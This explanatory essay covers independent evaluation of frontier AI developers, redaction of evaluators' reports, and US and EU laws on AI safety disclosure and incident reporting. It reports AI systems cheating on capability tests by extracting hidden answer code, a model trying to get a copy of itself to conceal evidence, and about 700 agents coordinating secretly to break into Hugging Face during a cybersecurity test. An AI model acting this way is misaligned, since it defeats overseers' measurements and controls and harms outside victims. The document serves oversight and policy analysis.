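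A favourable report is informative only if the evaluator could also have published an unfavourable one. If the company can block unfavourable conclusions, every published report will be favourable, whatever the evidence. The publication terms therefore matter about as much as access to the evidence, and they changed quickly in 2026.

### An evaluation that OpenAI could have blocked

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the finished model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the evaluation before METR published it.

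METR was unusually frank about these terms. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information but not interfere with the safety conclusions, and METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

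The results show how much can depend on private information. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

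| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. To the extent that those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion. Readers also have to trust that OpenAI didn't share the scores selectively.

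OpenAI had also told METR about the model's misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this mildly reassuring, because a company that notices clumsy misbehaviour would probably notice worse kinds. It added that a future model that seems better behaved might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour, and that a test before release can't settle whether it has. Settling that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

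### Four companies and a silent exit

METR had obtained better terms a month earlier for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot study of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could repeat in the public report, which METR also wrote. According to METR, the companies had "no editorial control" over the public text. They could still withhold facts or leave the study without METR announcing it.

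Letting companies leave silently presumably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it can distort the public report. Suppose ten companies join such a study, three have alarming results, and two of those three leave. The report will then cover eight companies, one with alarming results, so the rate will appear to be 13% instead of 30%. Under these terms, readers can't tell whether anyone left. Requiring METR to publish the number of departures, without names, would fix most of this with little burden on the companies.

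The report also drew on published system cards and METR's own tests of public models. Companies cannot redact this evidence, so the redactions matter less when an evaluator uses more of it.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

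Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to its systems or employees. The companies worried that these staff could carry secrets to a rival. One proposed precaution was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar an evaluator from being embedded at two companies at the same time.

The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who works at Anthropic in the spring and OpenAI in the autumn will know things about each company that the other would love to learn. But both precautions have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is sitting beside them, and evaluators who see only one company can't easily tell whether its practices are better or worse than a competitor's.

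Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters about a deeper problem: the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with the information needed to judge a risk. For example, competitors would like to know how much computing power a company uses for its own research, and so would anyone trying to work out how fast the next model will arrive.

In replies summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the terms both companies announced over the next five weeks fit the sources' account fairly well.

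### Anthropic's terms and the first report under redaction

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, the company can require redactions of some sensitive material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

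Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed readers what a redaction right means in practice. It examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing the research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models may improve them faster than it improves its precautions.

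According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

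The main measurement was Anthropic's version of a combined index of test scores. Since October 2025 that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

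Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold details that could help competitors move faster. This reason has some merit, because if the danger is that AI development is going too fast, publishing a method for doubling its speed would increase that danger.

But the redactions covered the evidence that readers most needed to see for themselves. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. An expert's summary is nearly as good as the original when the evidence points clearly one way. Because these researchers were unsure, other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they could not see it.

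The terms did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The timing was awkward for the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, pointed out that Amodei had called in September for a slower pace and that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November.

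### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November. They are METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

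Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in more detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe.

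Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

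The largest restriction is that Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use but is not allowed to publish any results about it. Only the committee will read those results, so the public will learn only about models already on the market. Yet an unreleased model can do damage if the company's staff rely on it.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its longer pilot, in which a team of six would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control over them or their successors. The team planned to look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo also insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

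It used them within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

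Both sides may believe their own account, since a phrase like "throughout training" can mean every stage of every model or a sample of stages from one model. A published scope that named the stages and the number of models would have let outsiders judge who was right. Still, without the right to complain in public, Apollo might have delivered a report with little in it in the spring, and readers could have concluded that there were no problems when Apollo had lacked the access to check.

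OpenAI's programme had already disappointed some people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who thought the pilot fell far short of that. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners but thinks the company is backing away from Altman's pledge.

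| Arrangement | Scope | What the company controls | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, published May 2026 | Risks from internal AI agents | Which non-public facts appear, and whether to leave silently | Whether redactions affected the conclusions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | One model before release | Approval of the text, with a legal right to block some conclusions | METR described the terms themselves |
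| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks on the pace of research | Redaction of any non-public information | That Anthropic used its right, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests | Choice of staff, access, redactions, all results on internal-only models | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |
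| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Four months on models that resist control | Scope, redactions, requests for delay | The conditions and limits of its work |

Between June and November, the two companies gave up much of their power over evaluators' conclusions, but they still had most of their earlier control over the evidence.

### How much an investigator can publish

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that an evaluator can publish far more than a verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave a first account at the end of the month, and METR published its own on 26 August.

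METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also looked into why, and the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the report showed matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

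These findings differ in how far a reader has to trust METR. Anyone with the logs could recount the agents. The motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote, and another investigator might read the same messages differently. Cotra, who worked on the report, thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can, even without METR's prompts and code.

The contrast with the November assessment of Anthropic probably has more to do with the subject than with the companies. A description of agents plotting on a message board is embarrassing, but it doesn't help a competitor train a better model. The break-in also had a victim outside OpenAI, Hugging Face, which published its own account, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet by redacting METR's. Evidence about computing power and research methods can help a competitor, and it involves no outside victim who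 could publish it.

Full publication may be easiest to demand for investigations of incidents, because a company can plausibly call its research plans a trade secret but would find it much harder to say that about the details of an incident.

### How to tell a harmless redaction from a material one

A redaction is harmless if seeing the missing passage wouldn't change a reader's view of the risk. Readers can't check this themselves, so they depend on what the evaluator tells them about the passage.

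METR has tried several ways of doing this. After its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published version left out: some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of it affected the conclusions, but the list is useful even to someone who doubts that. For example, a scientist who wants to know whether the model realised it was being tested will care about the missing extracts and can ignore the background.

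An evaluator can also judge what a company redacts from its own documents. Anthropic showed METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) assessed the redactions by criteria that included their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report and tried to mark each place where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

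The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe because a clear description would have revealed the redacted information.

Comparing the public and private versions of a document can reveal omissions that involve no blacked-out text. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

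The public sentence was true, but somebody who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.4, when the figure was 1.97, only 1.5% below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without reading both versions, which is a good argument for letting an outsider read them.

The invented medical chatbot shows what a good redaction statement might contain. Suppose an evaluator finds that 6% of the doses the chatbot gives in Swahili are wrong, and the company removes two passages from the report. One names the firm that translated the training text, and the other gives the error rate before an October update, which was 2%. Removing the first passage is harmless to parents, but removing the second is material, because a parent who got advice in September has less to worry about than one who got it in November,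 and because the lower earlier rate suggests that the company could reduce the errors by undoing the update.

Readers can't tell from the statement "some confidential information has been removed" whether the missing evidence was reassuring or worrying, so the statement is nearly useless. An evaluator could instead write, for example, that the company removed a passage about when the errors began, and that the passage made the evaluator more concerned. This would reveal almost nothing about the company's technology. Evaluators often say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions, but they could more often say whether the hidden evidence made them more or less concerned.

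Someone also has to be able to catch an evaluator who makes a false statement. Transluce's full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, which can act as a check on OpenAI's executives but isn't independent of OpenAI. Review by a regulator or a second evaluator would be more convincing. Failing that, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws. If the text ever came out in court, anyone could confirm it was the original and compare it with the redaction statement.

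### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

METR doesn't accept payment from companies for its risk assessments, though they do give it access and free use of their models. It is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it devices and desks. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an auditor goes easy on a client to keep the fee.

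But access is also valuable to evaluators, because without it they have less to publish and less to show their donors. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. So METR can evaluate models without an invitation, but it then has to work without internal documents and staff interviews.

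Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and addressed a question that Anthropic's own researchers couldn't settle.

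METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to companies. METR (2026) concluded in May that the same section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. That suggests a company will sometimes tolerate a critic, but this is one case, and Anthropic has tied its reputation to this kind of openness more closely than most companies have.

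A shortage of experts makes the social ties hard to avoid. Most people who understand how a frontier model can go wrong have worked at the companies or trained with people who work there. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should also be independent of the company, for example by owning no shares in it. A stricter rule that also barred social ties would exclude many of the people best able to spot a misleading test. Publishing more of the evidence, as Cotra wants, would make the ties matter less.

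Companies choose the questions as well as the evaluators. The arrangements above mostly deal with loss of control, deception and the speed of AI research, and SecureBio's specialty is biological weapons. No company has invited an embedded evaluator to check whether a chatbot recommends the right dose of medicine for a toddler. Uninvited researchers with ordinary accounts still have to look for such everyday errors.

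The greatest weakness is that all of this access depends on the companies' goodwill. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can end or reduce evaluators' access. The most an evaluator can then do is tell the public, as Apollo did, and hope that this harms the company more than the access would have. Compulsory audits would end the dependence on goodwill, but only legislators can impose them.

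## What does the law require companies to publish, and what may they withhold?

One American state has made audits compulsory, which would end evaluators' dependence on a company's goodwill. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a bill that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on these developers. The EU has its own rules, but the United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, although members of Congress have proposed one.

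The state and European rules work in much the same way. A company publishes its safety plan and a short account of its tests, sends more sensitive material to a regulator, and may black out parts of what it publishes.

### Who has to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duties to publish a safety plan and undergo audits begin only in 2028. Few models exceed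 the computing threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that computing power, and it has no revenue threshold. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

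The three American laws deal only with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

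This definition doesn't cover wrong doses, so the medical chatbot would fall outside it even if its Swahili advice poisoned sixty children in one day. The chatbot's maker probably isn't a frontier developer either if it built the chatbot on another company's model. That model's developer would have to list Swahili among the languages the model supports, but wouldn't have to say how well it works in Swahili.

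The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health. The poisoning of a child in Marseille could therefore count, if the underlying model contributed to the error and was powerful enough for the rules to cover it.

### What the public sees and what only a regulator sees

| Law | Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments; a yearly summary of incidents without names | Incident reports; regular summaries of the risks from models that staff use internally |
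| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a list of large developers that have registered | The same, plus the developers' contact details |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus the auditor's report with redactions and a summary of its findings | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk; the training data summary | The full framework and model reports; incident reports; technical documentation on request |

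A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The American laws list the subjects it must cover, such as when the company will bring in outside evaluators, but do not set a required level of safety for models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, calls this a "very light-touch approach". A company can be fined for breaking its framework, which makes its promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise less.

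For each new model, large developers only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. This probably matters more than the right to redact, because readers can see when a paragraph has been blacked out but can't tell when one has been left out of a summary. The company also doesn't have to explain why it left something out.

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in a summary, unless they were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Lying about a test result would break this rule. A statement like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", made when its central estimate was just below two, would be much harder to challenge because it was true.

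Developers report to the regulator, usually every three months, on models that only their staff use. California lets a developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made these reports public. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed that requirement to meet objections from opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

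### Deadlines and fines

| Law | When an incident report is due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | 72 hours, on much the same test | The same as New York |
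| EU | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large ones.

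The American fines are tiny for the companies concerned. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. An American fine would still be embarrassing, and a company that ignored several duties could face several fines. But only the state's attorney general can sue for them, so a person who thinks a company has hidden a risk can't enforce these laws directly.

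### One break-in under each law

Suppose a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased AI agent. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. It causes $2 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The developer discovers this on a Monday morning.

This is similar to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Merken and Scarcella, Anthropic has also reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

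SB 53 requires the developer to report only a "critical safety incident", and this break-in probably isn't one. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but $2 million is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had hidden its activity from the company's monitoring, lawyers could argue either way about whether the developer had to report it.

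New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadlines don't help if an incident isn't reportable under it. The next table assumes that all the laws are in force.

| Rules | Who would learn of the break-in, and when | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably nobody; if the deception clause applied, the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | At most, an anonymous entry in a yearly summary |
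| New York | Probably nobody; if it applied, an office in the Department of Financial Services by Thursday morning | The same |
| Illinois | Probably nobody; if it applied, the emergency agency and the attorney general by Thursday morning | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office within five days, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing automatically |
| US securities rules | Investors, within four business days of the company deciding that the incident was material to them | What happened, when, and the likely effect on the company |
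| State data breach laws | People whose personal information was exposed, and sometimes regulators; deadlines vary | Whatever those people choose to share |

The EU is most likely to hear about the break-in quickly. But its rules apply to models on the European market, so the developer might argue that they don't cover an unreleased one. The securities rules apply only to companies with publicly traded shares, which OpenAI didn't have in July. They also depend on what would matter to investors, and a large company may well decide that $2 million wouldn't.

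If a developer's AI agent hacks a company, none of the three state AI laws requires the developer to tell that company. That company has the most urgent need to know, because it has to find out what the agent copied and whether it left anything behind.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The committee's analysis helps explain the omission. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, which left out some near misses and smaller losses of control. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

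### Who checks a redaction

The three states use almost the same redaction clause. Under SB 53, a developer may redact what is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the redacted text for five years.

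Redactions in California and New York must be "necessary", but no one has the job of checking whether they are. Suppose a company removes the share of dangerous requests that got past its filter and writes "removed to protect public safety" in its place. Readers couldn't tell from the note whether the figure was 3% or 40%. The attorney general could investigate and sue, and the evidence should still exist because of the five-year rule. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that particular redaction.

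Illinois relies at least partly on auditors to check what companies redact. The auditor can read the unredacted version of everything the company publishes under the law, and must report material departures from the section that contains the redaction rule. The company pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company can also require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes.

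The weakness is that the company may then redact the auditor's report. If the auditor wrote that the company had hidden a bad test result by calling it a trade secret, the company could try to remove that sentence on the same grounds. It would have to justify this second redaction, but state officials are entitled only to the redacted report. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials might obtain a full copy, but it doesn't require the company to hand one over.

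The EU's Code is better on this point because European officials can compare what a company publishes with the full version. Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports. They also publish summaries, from which they can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards if made public. Readers still have to trust the officials to compare the two versions and to object when a company removes too much.

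### Employees who know what is missing

An employee who has read the unredacted document can tell the authorities which redactions to examine. Whistleblower protection is therefore useful against corporate secrecy, particularly where the law doesn't assign anyone to check what companies redact.

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to being fired, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports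 through it.

But the protection covers few people. A "covered employee" is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees a falsified report doesn't qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may protect them if they report a violation. Legislators removed contractors from the bill shortly before it passed. Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* how such late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

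SB 53 also doesn't protect somebody who goes to a newspaper. This limits the damage from a mistaken or malicious leak, and lets an employee hand over trade secrets without making them public. But if the attorney general does nothing, the employee has no further protected step under this law. The EU's broader whistleblower rules cover contractors as well as employees, and sometimes protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act.

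New York's law has no whistleblower section, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. Illinois copied much of California's whistleblower section but left out the burden of proof rule, and relies on its general whistleblower law for the rest. The Illinois law also seems to contain a mistake, because it exempts employees' reports made under "Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Another exemption might still keep such reports confidential, but employees deciding whether to risk their careers probably wouldn't want to rely on it.

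None of this would help an engineer who learned that the company that makes the medical chatbot was hiding the chatbot's error rate in Swahili, because a wrong dose isn't a catastrophic risk. The engineer would have to rely on general employment law.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that is about to sell shares to the public must also warn investors of important risks. Anthropic's documents for its 2026 share offering were unusually frank. The company said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

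This is more informative than the usual warning that AI may produce inaccurate output. It comes from a company that knows its own models well, and it says safety work could fall behind. Anthropic could also have lost customers or investors by publishing it.

Even so, the warning is less of an admission than it appears, because describing a risk in advance makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company hid it. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything that might go wrong, and a reader can't tell from the warning whether Anthropic thought the chance was 1% or 30%. Such documents are also partly sales material. The Associated Press also reported that Anthropic presented the share offering itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

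Warnings in a share offering describe what might happen. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, the four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents also requires it to quickly disclose any actual break-in that investors would care about. The state AI laws can require a faster report, but only to officials. Because the securities rule is meant for investors, a serious danger to other people can stay private if it would cost the company little.

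### Reporting to government alone

The state laws send incident reports to officials and exempt them from public records requests. California's legislators justified the exemption in SB 53 by saying that the reports may contain information that would threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report for the first few days after a break-in, before the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

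Confidential reporting probably also makes companies more candid, because a developer will be more willing to tell an emergency office about a near miss if competitors and customers won't read about it.

These arguments weaken with time. Once the developer has fixed the problem, a basic published account is much less useful to attackers, and other developers could use it to check their own systems. Under SB 53 the state may pass reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law provides no way to send them to other developers. If two companies test their agents in the same faulty way, the second may learn nothing from the first's accident.

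The public also can't tell whether officials acted on a report. Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent evaded its monitoring, and the emergency office has nobody who can judge how serious that is. A second incident follows in June. The office's yearly summary would list two incidents without naming the company, and readers couldn't tell that the office had done nothing about the first report.

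New York's new regulatory office can write rules that require companies to report or publish more, including information after a critical safety incident. It could, for example, require a public account of the incident once the company has made repairs. The office doesn't have to do this, and large developers will presumably lobby against it.

### The secret American testing framework

Governments also keep secrets about AI. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for testing the most powerful models. According to Crowell & Moring, the executive order behind it didn't set the amount of computing power that would bring a model into the system, and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the framework is for judging which frontier models can be released, and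 that almost nobody outside knows what is in it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, could learn little from them except that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

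The two sides reached an agreement that month. In November, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the nonprofit Protect Democracy in a letter that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

As with companies' own tests, there are fair reasons to keep the questions secret, especially if they check whether a model can break into military networks. But officials could say which kinds of danger they test for, who decides, and what happens if a model does badly, without revealing how any test works.

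Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secret terms known only to powerful politicians and companies are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". For example, if officials clear one company's model in a week and hold up its competitor's for three months, outsiders need to know the criteria to tell whether the second model was more dangerous or officials favored the first company because of its connections. A voluntary system doesn't remove this risk, because a company that wants government contracts may feel that it has to take part.

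Protect Democracy has one advantage over someone who objects to a company's redactions, because a judge in a Freedom of Information case can read the withheld pages in private and order their release. The state AI laws give ordinary readers no similar way to challenge redactions in a safety report.

California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a testing agreement were such a contract and prohibited the company from revealing a result, the company could argue that it no longer had to publish that result. The courts would then have to decide what counts as a strict conflict.

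### The free-speech objection

xAI's free-speech argument against California's training data law could also be used against the laws on catastrophic risk, and in one respect it is stronger there. Courts generally allow governments to require plain facts about a product. SB 53 asks companies for facts, such as a model's release date, but also for their assessment of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, a subject on which experts disagree.

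In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this forced the companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make much the same argument against having to discuss whether its products might escape human control.

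California has a reasonable answer, because SB 53 mainly requires a developer to explain how it tests its models and what it found, which is closer to a factual statement about a product than to a political opinion. A developer that considers the danger negligible can publish that view, as long as it holds it in good faith and has reasonable grounds. The rule against misleading statements is harder to defend, because the state would have to decide in court which claims about a disputed risk are misleading.

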